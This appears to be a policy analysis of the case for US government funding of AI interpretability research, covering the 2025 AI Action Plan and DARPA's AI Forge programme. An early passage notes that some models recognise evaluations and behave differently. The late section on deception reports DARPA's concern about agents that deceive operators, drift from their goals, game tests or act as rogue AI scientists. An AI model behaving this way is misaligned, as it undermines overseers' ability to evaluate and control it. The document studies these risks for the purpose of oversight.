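# The adoption and reliability case for government funding of AI interpretability

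## The argument and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the study of why an AI model behaves as it does, chiefly by examining the computations inside it. Much of the research began out of concern about AI safety or out of scientific curiosity. Governments that want AI to spread quickly now have another reason to fund it. Hospitals and armed forces hesitate to use systems that nobody can explain, so research that explains those systems should speed their adoption. This argument, the adoption rationale, appears in America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, which the think tank CNAS reproduces with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). It is also the premise of AI Forge, a university research programme that US agencies announced in June 2026.

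Three agencies back AI Forge. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the US military. NSF, the National Science Foundation, is the main US funder of academic computer science. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the US standards institute, and tests AI models. On the programme's website, DARPA "hypothesizes" that research rival firms can share will accelerate adoption by industry and federal agencies. This is an empirical claim and could turn out to be false.

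The problem is older than language models. In the mid-1990s, a large US project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The next step was a clinical trial, and the project had to decide which model it could use.

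A less accurate system that learned readable rules had produced the odd rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that treated asthmatics as low risk would send them home. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they could not find out what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, and the network would then send them home too. The project therefore used logistic regression instead of the network.

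An official who must approve a language model for hospital triage or military planning today is in much the same position, but with a far larger model. The developer can provide test scores and a description of the training, but often cannot explain a specific output. *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*, a commentary from the advocacy group ARI, treats this as a national security risk.

The pneumonia story is close to the best possible example for the adoption rationale, but it still fits only loosely. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma error, and it was acceptable because someone could see the faulty weight and change its sign. No one ever explained the neural network. When Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, they used a model designed to be readable, a sum of 56 curves and heat maps that a doctor could inspect one at a time. It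 reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so on that data the readable design sacrificed little or no accuracy. But each patient had only 46 attributes, and a language model is too complex to describe in 56 charts, which is why proponents argue for research.

### Five links

Spelled out, the adoption rationale is a chain:

1. Public money produces better interpretability methods.
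2. The methods produce faithful understanding, that is, an account of what caused an output and not merely a plausible story about it.
3. The understanding shows that a system is reliable, or lets engineers repair it.
4. The official who approves the system accepts that evidence.
5. Use rises.

The conclusion depends on all five links. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. These figures are only an illustration, since most of the links can hold in part. Use could also rise even if the middle links failed, because a persuasive but false explanation might increase it without improving understanding. That would look like success on an adoption chart, even though it is not the outcome the argument describes.

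### Interpretability and explainability

Suppose the pneumonia network printed a line beside each prediction, such as "low risk: normal temperature, no cancer, under 50." A doctor could follow that. Explainability means producing reasons that a user, customer or regulator can follow, whether or not the network relied on them, while interpretability means finding out what the network did rely on. Language models widen the gap between the two because they will write a fluent account of their own reasoning on request. DARPA's guide for research teams, *AI Forge* (2026), warns that automated explanations can become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

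Definitions of interpretability vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. The survey reserves "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines a model's internals and makes causal claims about them. DARPA's definition is broader and covers the "behavior, decisions, and impacts" of AI systems, including failures that an investigator must trace without access to the internals. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for its scientific content. The choice of definition affects what public funding buys, because under DARPA's a government could fund interpretability and receive a good logging system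 rather than research on model internals.

Testing a model's outputs can miss problems that looking inside it might reveal. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers while one relies on sound patterns and the other on brittle shortcuts. They add that tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Some recent models also recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Testing would also have missed the pneumonia network's error about asthma. Its test patients came from the same records as its training patients, in which the asthmatics were already in intensive care, so the error would have improved its score.

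### How the methods work

Take one patient, a 60-year-old with asthma, to whom the network assigns a 5 per cent risk of death when the average is 11 per cent. (The patient and the results below are invented.)

**Feature attribution** divides a prediction among the inputs. One common family of methods starts from the average prediction and assigns each input a share of the difference. For example, asthma subtracts 4 points, normal temperature subtracts 3, and age adds 1, bringing the total to 5. A doctor would spot the asthma entry at once. The method identifies which inputs mattered, but not how the network combined them. It can also mislead. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a flaw in a tool meant to explain that model.

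**Probes** test the layers between a network's input and output. These layers turn each patient's record into long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher collects the activations for thousands of patients, labels each patient by whether the hospital used intensive care, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about intensive care. An ordinary probe cannot show whether the network uses that information to set the risk score. The researcher must also think of testing for intensive care beforehand.

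**Sparse autoencoders** need no such guess. Single neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller piece of machinery that rewrites the activations, *h*, as a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from it. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the step that rebuilds the activations. The left-hand term measures the error in rebuilding. The right-hand term grows with the size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Each entry in *z* is also called a feature, confusingly, since it is internal and has nothing to do with the columns of the patient record. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, applied a dictionary of about 16,000 features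 to one layer of the model MedGemma 4B. Only about 77 were active at a time, and together they left 0.54 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained.

People, or another AI model, then examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature. In the pneumonia network, one feature might be active for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, all of whom doctors treat early. Caruana and colleagues found that their readable model predicted a lower risk for all three groups, and suspected that early treatment was the reason in each case. The 1990s project lacked a discovery of that kind about its neural network. The discovery would still be only a candidate, since Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part.

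**Ablation and steering** test the candidate feature. In ablation, the researcher sets the feature to zero and runs the model on the same patient again. In steering, the researcher turns the feature up or down, or adds a chosen direction to the activations. If the asthmatic's risk jumps from 5 to 14 per cent while other patients' scores barely move, the feature was helping to cause the low score. If nothing changes, either the feature had no effect on the score or another part of the network compensated for the change. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) applies this approach to models that write medical reports, altering single features to see which type of clinical error each one controls. Intervention lets a researcher go beyond "this feature mattered", which DARPA considers too weak for national security, and make a claim about causes.

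### Reliability, trust, permission and use

Advocates of the adoption rationale tend not to distinguish between reliability, trust, permission and use. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as intended under the conditions in which people will use it. Trust is an attitude held by a person, such as a doctor or a commander. Permission is a decision by somebody with the authority to refuse. Use is what people then do with the system. ARI combines the first three in one short passage. Under a heading about building trust, it compares evaluations of AI systems to approvals by the FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, and adds that evaluations can help ensure reliable performance.

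A system can easily have one of these four without the others. The pneumonia network was the more accurate model but did not get permission. A hospital can license a triage tool that its nurses then ignore. A well-written explanation can raise a doctor's trust in a system without changing its error rate, which makes matters worse if the doctor was right to be wary. The useful form of trust is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Evidence about any one of the four is weak evidence about the others, and studies that measure trust are the easiest to read too much into.

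### What would break each link

The link from money to methods fails if funded programmes produce methods that do not work on the models people want to deploy, or that developers would have produced anyway. The evidence is the record of earlier programmes and how it compares with what companies publish unprompted.

*Methods to faithful understanding.* Controlled experiments can resolve much of this question. A researcher can plant a known mechanism in a model and check whether the method finds it, or alter the mechanism identified in an explanation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. It also matters how the method compares with simpler tools. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which AI agents with tools that read activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

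*Understanding to reliability or repair.* This is probably the step that people most often assume. With readable models it can work well. The editing tool in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) let its users delete the asthma effect from a pneumonia model and smooth out a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. In that kind of model the curve is the computation, so a change to the curve changes the prediction. (Somebody still had to know medicine: the edit set the effect of asthma to zero, and one could argue that it should raise the risk.)

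A probe can detect a problem without providing a way to correct it. In a test of clinical triage, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that probes could identify hazardous cases from a language model's activations with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's answers lagged behind that signal by more than 50 percentage points. The study then tried four interpretability methods for correcting the answers. Only one fixed more errors than it caused, and only at high strength, and it corrected fewer than a quarter of the hazards the model had missed. This is one study of one task, but few studies directly test whether understanding a model's internals helps to correct its behavior. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems "largely untested". Inspection can also reveal a fault that nobody knows how to fix, in which case the model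 should be used less.

*Evidence to approval.* An official deciding whether to approve a system may want evidence other than interpretability, such as a clinical trial or a long record of safe operation, or may approve the system without asking how it works. The text of the rules and the files on past approvals are evidence on this point. DARPA's guide treats interpretability as only one part of an assurance case, alongside monitoring and containment. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. The guide discusses giving "authorization and certification officials" confidence in connection with benchmarks for adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to perform while someone is trying to make it fail.

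*Approval to use.* Deployment records are the best evidence here, particularly if they show whether adoption grew faster where explanations improved than where they did not. If opaque systems spread just as quickly, a lack of understanding was not what held them back. Surveys are easier to get but weaker, because a manager who names poor explainability as a barrier is giving an opinion, and may well find another reason to wait once that barrier is gone.

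## What growth-first policy documents say about interpretability

Growth-first policy documents are government AI strategies whose main stated aim is faster innovation and use, with limiting harm a lesser concern. The leading American example is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which gives a much shorter version of the five-link chain in a five-sentence paragraph on interpretability. The plan states that engineers know in outline how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, and that unpredictability can make advanced AI hard to use in "defense, national security, or other applications where lives are at stake". The plan adds that fundamental breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States use AI more fully "in high-stakes national security domains".

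The argument depends on prediction. Studying a model's internals is one way to predict what it will do, and testing it at length is another, but the paragraph gives no reason to prefer the first. (One reason is that tests can miss faults like the pneumonia network's.)

The paragraph also does not justify the other two subjects in its heading, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control means techniques for keeping a system within the bounds its operators set. An army would want control and robustness against attack even in a system it understood completely. The House Science Committee's briefing for a January 2026 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, described robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China.

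The White House then recommends three actions:

1. DARPA should lead a technology development programme on all three subjects with CAISI and NSF. This became AI Forge.
2. The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the document that guides federal investment in AI research, should give priority to fundamental advances in the three subjects.
3. The Department of Defense (now the Department of War in official documents), the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should coordinate a hackathon. Researchers from US universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws.

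The defence news site Breaking Defense describes the hackathons as open invitations for outside experts to stage harmless attacks and report what they find. The Pentagon began this practice with its "Hack the Pentagon" competition in the last year of the Obama administration. A hackathon can expose a fault in a model, but someone still has to work out which computation caused it.

Interpretability has its own heading in the Plan, which is more than most research topics get, but none of the three actions under it comes with a budget, a deadline or a measure of success. The heading includes the word "invest" but no amount. The White House was more specific under the next heading, on evaluations, where it tells CAISI to convene meetings at least twice a year. ARI describes the few lines on interpretability as a call for "major investment", whereas the AEI article *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025),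 published five days after the Plan, lists interpretability among the high-stakes gaps that the Plan overlooks.

### A separate diagnosis of slow adoption

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* lists interpretability separately from adoption. The official web page has 15 headings under the pillar on innovation, and three of them concern adoption: one in general, one in government and one in the Department of Defense.

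The White House argues that the bottleneck is slow adoption by large, established organisations, and no longer necessarily the supply of models and tools. It says healthcare is especially slow, and blames several factors, including "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", complicated regulation, and the lack of agreed standards for governing AI and reducing its risks.

The "lack of understanding" in the first cause can mean two things, and interpretability could help mainly with the second. A hospital manager may not understand a triage tool because she has never used one, which a month's trial might fix. Or she may not understand it because nobody does, including the company that built it. The Plan's remedies mostly suit the first case. It recommends that regulators such as the FDA and the SEC, which oversees securities markets, enable regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised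 settings where companies and researchers can try out AI tools quickly, provided that they share the data and results. NIST would bring together industry, academics and others in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The aim is a "try-first" culture. On this view, people come to trust a tool by using it and seeing the results, without anyone having to examine how the model works internally.

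In the same section, the White House also asks the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to regularly assess how far American national security bodies have adopted AI tools compared with those of competitors and adversaries. These assessments could help test the adoption rationale. If detailed enough, they might show over time whether use grew faster where interpretability had improved. But the White House does not connect the assessments to interpretability research, so it never states how much extra adoption the research should produce, or by when.

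### How far the promise extends

The interpretability paragraph describes the problem more broadly than the benefit. The problem extends to "other applications where lives are at stake", which includes hospitals, but the sentence about what breakthroughs will achieve mentions only national security. Neither description covers a bank deciding on loans, where lives are rarely at stake. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also presents the item as a response to unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security applications.

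The Plan discusses regulated industries under evaluations, not interpretability. The White House writes that rigorous evaluations can be a critical tool for defining and measuring reliability and performance in those industries, and that regulators should explore using them when they apply existing law to AI. It also wants testbeds in fields including transportation and healthcare delivery. Under the Plan, then, a bank or device maker would demonstrate reliability by measuring what the system does.

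The broader claim comes mostly from outside the Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes a growing desire to use AI in high-stakes settings, from the military to "key sectors of the economy", and treats the opacity of the most advanced systems as the obstacle. It recommends that the government invest in interpretability research, sign research agreements with experts and favour interpretable AI when it buys systems. DARPA also goes further than the Plan, since the hypothesis on the AI Forge website covers adoption by industry as well as by federal agencies.

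These extensions are reasonable. If opacity makes a model too unpredictable for a field hospital, it may well make it too unpredictable for a civilian one. But the argument becomes harder to support the further a sector is from defence, because civilian sectors have their own regulators and standards of evidence. The Action Plan's interpretability paragraph does not claim that interpretability will bring AI into banking, so an advocate who cites the plan for that claim is going beyond what the paragraph says.

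### The priority in later documents

White House budget memoranda set out which research agencies should favour when they draft their spending requests. The memoranda are signed by the directors of OMB, which prepares the president's budget, and OSTP, which handles science policy. Only Congress can appropriate money, but an agency official can cite a memorandum when defending a programme.

The memorandum for fiscal year 2027 came out in September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, and put AI and quantum computing at the top of its priorities (Axios, *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, 2025). *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) names several areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, including "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and adversarial robustness,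 resilience and security. It lists better evaluation methods as an additional priority. The reason given for the areas of emphasis is continued American leadership in the field, and the memorandum does not repeat the Action Plan's argument about prediction and high-stakes use.

The next memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, July 2026), does not mention interpretability. It treats AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. Its central AI project is the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The memorandum describes the mission as a way to apply AI across science "rather than crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant".

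An agency requesting money for interpretability in fiscal 2028 could no longer cite a mention of it by name, as it could with the 2027 memorandum, but it could still make a case. Kratsios and Vought favour foundational research whose payoffs are distant, widely shared and hard for a private company to capture, and they want agencies to prioritise AI work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. Interpretability fits that description if companies underinvest in it. A sceptical budget examiner could reply that the leading AI companies already pay for such research, so agencies should leave this subfield alone.

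The omission is only weak evidence that the White House has lost interest. The three agencies had announced AI Forge the month before, and a list of new priorities need not include an existing programme. Interpretability was also back on a White House list within weeks. The *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which Congress requires after each National Security Strategy, came out on 17 August, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*. An appendix to the strategy lists 14 critical technology areas. One is AI and autonomy, and "Interpretability and control" is the ninth of its 12 subfields.

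The strategy contains only those three words on the subject. Agencies must give a "dedicated focus" to American leadership in each of the 14 areas, but not in each subfield, so an agency could comply by funding work on drone swarms instead. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) points out that the subfields only illustrate what an area covers. It also notes a promise of more detailed plans for individual technologies, so a plan for AI could still explain why interpretability is on the list.

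The rest of the strategy is more awkward for the adoption rationale. National security is the one domain where the Action Plan promised a benefit from interpretability, and faster adoption of technology there is one of the strategy's main goals. The White House proposes to achieve it by rewarding innovators, cutting administrative and regulatory burdens, and speeding up procurement. If officials believed that opacity was a major obstacle to military use of AI, this would have been a natural place to write it down. (The strategy covers everything from submarines to space launch, so its general remedies may simply be the ones that apply to all of them.)

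### The Strategic Plan

The second of the Action Plan's three recommendations depends on a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which does not yet seem to exist. Successive administrations issued earlier versions in 2016, 2019 and 2023. *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued in April by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 version. The stated aim was to secure America's position as "the unrivaled world leader" in AI. The think tank ITIF replied in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "unlocking AI" should be the guiding goal. It also asked for research that links the technical design of AI systems to their performance, which could include some work on interpretability.

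The consultation closed in May 2025. In June, NITRD published the responses in *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), with a statement that the new plan would map out federal research over the next three to five years. The Action Plan called the new plan "forthcoming" that July. In January 2026, the House Science Committee could cite only the request for information. OSTP had apparently still not published the plan by early October 2026, more than 17 months after it asked for comments.

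The latest edition is still the Biden White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Unlike the growth-first documents, it argues that to seize the opportunities of AI, "the Nation must first work to manage its risks". It puts explainability next to privacy, under a strategy on ethical, legal and social implications. It also calls for techniques to explain and interpret the outputs of large models, in a passage about fabricated answers, harmful biases and attacks.

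The two plans differ less than their opening lines suggest. The 2023 plan also calls research into assurance and trust "essential for using AI in all fields", and particularly important where safety is involved. This is close to the adoption rationale that the Action Plan gave two years later. The Biden administration presented AI use as something that follows once the risks are under control, while the Trump administration presents it as the goal and opacity as an obstacle. A research team could probably have submitted much the same proposal under either administration.

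### Progress after a year

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the public record on all 103 of the Plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It classed 7 as completed, 54 as partially implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as not publicly verifiable. Some of the work on those 33 may be happening out of public view, so they are not necessarily failures.

CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary one of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, though the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the findings. In national security, the president has directed agencies by memorandum to speed up their access to advanced models. The government is therefore speeding up adoption in the field where the Action Plan said opacity could hinder it, before AI Forge has had time to produce much.

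The Wilson Center's text does not score the three interpretability actions individually, but it notes that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document or announcing a programme. The first interpretability action is of this kind, because DARPA and its partners need only launch something to complete it, even if the research never helps a hospital or military unit use AI.

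## What the AI Forge programme funds and what it leaves out

AI Forge, which DARPA launched on 1 June 2026, carries out the first of the Action Plan's three interpretability recommendations almost exactly as written. DARPA "hypothesizes" that the research will speed adoption by industry and federal agencies. The hypothesis will be hard to check because DARPA treats interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness as a package. If agencies adopted AI faster in 2028, that alone would not show which of the three had caused it. The guide for research teams includes no plan to measure adoption, and the programme could meet DARPA's criteria for success without agencies using AI any more than before. Those criteria are new techniques and a lasting partnership between government and companies, with shared tools, standards and benchmarks.

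### From workshop to award

The research questions came from a workshop in January 2026, where eight frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, met chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. In June, DARPA published 15 challenges, five on each subject, and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 replies. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), shows how much the agency cares about speed. Each university had to state whether it had ever signed a subcontract with the government's standard terms within 30 days of being selected and, if not, which terms had delayed it.

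GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists the remaining steps in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme, sends a call for proposals to member universities. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge. A Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to a Pitch Day, hears their pitches, and picks the winners. Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each winning team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council. A new call should follow about every six months, and losing teams can revise their ideas and try again.

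Limiting each institution to one abstract keeps the number of submissions manageable, but a university with four strong interpretability groups gets the same single entry as a university with none. Researchers in those groups can partly get around the limit by joining teams led by other universities, which does not use up their own institution's entry.

The companies stay involved after the workshop. Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge for DARPA, charts the programme's structure in *Frontier AI for National Security*. Frontier companies sit on a scientific advisory board, supply computing power and credits for using their models, and receive intellectual property and early software in return. A second board, for national security, contributes use cases and realistic data. On its programme page, DARPA tells the companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future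 AI systems. Their involvement is valuable because university teams rarely get to work with frontier models, but it also gives the companies some say in how others will check their products.

For interpretability, the kind of access matters more than the amount. GovSignals tells applicants that the first cycle will provide cloud services and asks them to estimate how many model credits they need. Credits for a commercial model usually let researchers send prompts and receive answers, but training a probe or a sparse autoencoder requires the model's activations, which companies do not normally sell. DARPA promises "access to frontier-scale compute and models" without specifying whether that includes the internals. Teams could instead study openly released models on rented computers. A method that works on those might well work on commercial models too, but someone would still have to show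 that it does.

The teams' work should be free for others to use. GovSignals encourages the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code, and the government may approve similar licences. DARPA had already told universities that were unwilling to share their intellectual property not to reply to its request. Open licensing is one of the programme's better features for adoption, because a hospital supplier could use a tool built for the Navy without asking permission, and outside researchers could check whether it works.

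### The sums involved

In June, DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million "or higher". The first cycle then had a cap of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overhead. Teams itemise computing costs separately, outside the cap, and GovSignals gives no fixed ceiling for them.

DARPA anticipates "several" awards a year. If it made six, three in each half-yearly cycle, they would total $4.5 million a year at the bottom of the announced range ($750,000 per project), $9 million at the first-cycle cap ($1.5 million per project), and $18 million at $3 million per project. Computing and administration would be extra. If two of the six awards went to interpretability at the first-cycle cap, the field would receive $3 million a year, enough for 15 researchers at an assumed $200,000 each, including overhead.

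Six is a guess, and doubling it would double every figure, but the money would be spread thinly under almost any reading of "several". Three awards in the first cycle would leave at least 12 of the 15 challenges without a project. If all 129 institutions that GovSignals lists had applied, about one in 43 would have won an award.

No award seems to be public yet. GovSignals' site showed no active projects on 26 August 2026, two days after the application deadline given by Granted AI, a grants directory. In late November the programme's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed no awards and still gave 23 October as the date for the next schedule. Riverside Research may still be negotiating, or DARPA may have made awards without publicising them. Either way, a 12-month project that began in December 2026 would not finish until December 2027, so AI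 Forge can provide no evidence about the adoption rationale before then.

### What DARPA counts as interpretability

Imagine an AI agent that schedules fuel deliveries to military bases. One week it sends a base half of what it needs. (The agent and its mistakes are invented, but the five interpretability challenges are not.)

The challenge on causal interpretability is to find which mechanism inside the model led to the short delivery. A team might find a feature that is active when an exercise has been cancelled, switch it off, and see whether the full order returns. DARPA also wants to know how such mechanisms behave under stress and whether they change while the system is running. Operators should be able to use the answers to predict the model's behaviour. Of the five challenges, this one is closest to the Action Plan's complaint that opaque models are hard to predict. DARPA mentions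 a second use, examining models trained on scientific data for concepts that human scientists have missed.

Suppose instead that the mistake began with a garbled message from a supplier 300 steps earlier. Teams working on the long-horizon failures challenge would have to trace the cause "without access to model internals", by building tools that monitor the agent and keep records that others can verify. They could replay the sequence with the message corrected and see whether the delivery changes. This approach would suit an agency that rents a company's model without access to its internals, which is probably common among government buyers.

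A logistics officer and a software engineer would want different explanations of the shortage. Under the heading of automated interpretability, DARPA wants systems that write both without an expert having to study each case, and that work on images, audio and sensor data as well as text. It also asks for continuous verification of the explanations. This is mostly explainability, but DARPA sensibly adds that the explanations must be faithful.

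The challenge on agents covers whole sequences of actions rather than single outputs. Investigators would follow how the agent formed its goal, made its plan, used its tools and updated its memory. DARPA suggests "behavioral 'fingerprints'" that identify common kinds of failure, and methods for tracing odd behaviour to a particular part of the training. Some of this would require activations, but good records of what the agent did would be enough for much of it.

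The last of the five is about how to evaluate AI systems that carry out scientific research, especially when they know more than the experts who would normally check them. Proofs and code can be tested fairly directly, but a promising hypothesis may take years to confirm. DARPA proposes better ways to collect expert judgements, AI systems that act as judges, and tests of whether those judges are reliable. This topic has little to do with the fuel agent. It also has not much to do with interpretability, since an evaluator could do all this without looking inside the AI system being evaluated.

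Only the challenge on causal interpretability plainly requires research on model internals, so a budget analyst who counted all the money under this heading as such research would probably overstate the total. The other challenges may still be worth funding, since an official may find a verified record of 300 steps more persuasive than a map of features. But if adoption then rose, the cause might be better record-keeping, which would support a different argument from the one in the Action Plan.

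### The second cycle

DARPA planned from the start to revise the challenges every six months. The second set, which GovSignals posted this autumn, is shorter and adds a fourth research area, or thrust.

| Thrust | Challenges in Cycle 1 | Challenges in Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| AI control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

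Interpretability's share of the listed challenges fell from 33 to 22 per cent. Much of the fall came from moving the challenge on evaluating AI for science to the assurance thrust, where it fits better. Without that challenge, the Cycle 1 share would have been 27 per cent. The list is also a poor guide to spending, since the council could choose several projects on one challenge and none on another.

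The two remaining interpretability challenges are "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". DARPA introduces them by asking whether researchers can detect failures early enough to act, establish what caused them, and find out how to correct them. Correction is an addition to the first cycle, in which DARPA used interpretability for diagnosis and left most of the correcting to the control thrust. The new question covers the step from understanding a failure to repairing it, which mostly failed in the clinical triage experiment. Neither title requires a team to study internals, though. A team could, for example, predict failures by watching the system's behaviour closely.

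The assurance thrust addresses the next link, between evidence and approval. It concerns how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change, since an approval can go out of date. DARPA is also trying another route to assurance through a programme called CLARA. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA as integrating machine learning with automated reasoning, so that logical proofs can help verify what a system does.

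DARPA drew up the new list before any project from the first cycle could have finished, so the changes cannot reflect what the programme's own research found. They may reflect advances elsewhere in AI, or second thoughts about 15 separate challenges. Because projects last 12 months and DARPA revises the list every six months, each revision will come before some of the results are available.

The Cycle 2 page also uses CAISI's new name, CAISSI. In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST's page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Pentagon's AI office, which also sponsors AI Forge, became the Super Intelligence Office in November. According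 to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the old one under Marine Corps guidance, which does not change the rules on security, buying and responsible use.

A reported staff change could matter more than the name. The administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. NIST's list of the centre's tasks is mainly evaluations, security guidance and voluntary standards, and does not mention interpretability, so the centre's contribution to AI Forge may depend a good deal on who stays and what interests them.

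### Deception, misalignment and catastrophe

Although AI Forge is built around adoption and framed in terms of national security, its guide covers the dangers that drew many people to interpretability, such as models that deceive their operators or pursue goals of their own. DARPA wants testers to probe agents for "deception and goal drift" and to estimate the risk of "rare but catastrophic failures". It warns that capable agents can recognise a test and game it. It cites internal misalignment, where a system's learned goals diverge from what its operator intends, as a reason to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy. It also considers an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior".

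Almost all of these passages belong to the control thrust, which covers ways to steer AI systems, keep track of their components, contain them, correct them during use and predict how they will perform. The word "deception" occurs once under interpretability, in a warning that helpful-sounding explanations could become a way to deceive people. DARPA does not ask researchers in any of the five interpretability challenges to find out from a model's activations whether it is deceiving someone, though a team could propose this under causal interpretability and the council might like the idea.

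DARPA also defines misalignment as a departure from the operator's intent, so a system that carried out a reckless order would count as aligned. This is a natural definition for a defence agency, and preventing systems from ignoring orders is a large part of what most safety researchers want too. But the definition leaves out harm that a system does by obeying. Making AI follow a government's wishes more reliably does not help a citizen who is worried about how that government might use it.

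### Who is missing

The gaps are easier to see in whom the programme serves. DARPA's guide does not mention hospitals, banks or insurers, although the adoption hypothesis covers industry. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. Neither the FDA nor any financial regulator is on the list, so the officials who must approve a diagnostic tool or a lending model have no formal say in what evidence the research should produce.

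Medical researchers can take part, but their projects must address a national security challenge. The University of Kansas Medical Center Research Institute is listed as a participating institution, and GovSignals confirms that a team may be able to use restricted data about human subjects. The strongest argument for civilian benefit is that civilian and national security systems share the same underlying technology. If a team found a dependable way to identify the cause of an error in a language model, the method could work as well on a triage assistant as on a fuel planner, and the open licence would let a hospital supplier use it. Someone would still have to turn the result into evidence that a civilian regulator accepts, which AI Forge does not fund.

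The guide discusses explanations for operators, personnel, decision-makers and the officials who certify systems, but not for the people about whom systems make decisions, who usually need something different. An engineer wants to know which mechanism caused an error, while someone wrongly flagged as a security risk wants to know which facts counted against her and how to dispute them. The omission matters less for the fuel agent, which makes no decisions about individuals, but the intelligence agencies among the sponsors surely use systems that do.

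Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. Companies and nonprofit research groups cannot apply themselves, but may join as subcontractors if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories, federally funded research centres and the research centres that universities run for the Pentagon cannot take part, even in a supporting role. Excluding the university-run centres is odd, because in June DARPA had asked universities to describe any agreements with these centres, which could supply engineers for work that needs a lot of computing. In the same request, DARPA said that key researchers would probably have to be citizens or permanent residents. The later rules are somewhat looser, since a foreign researcher on a work visa can serve as technical lead, though not as principal investigator.

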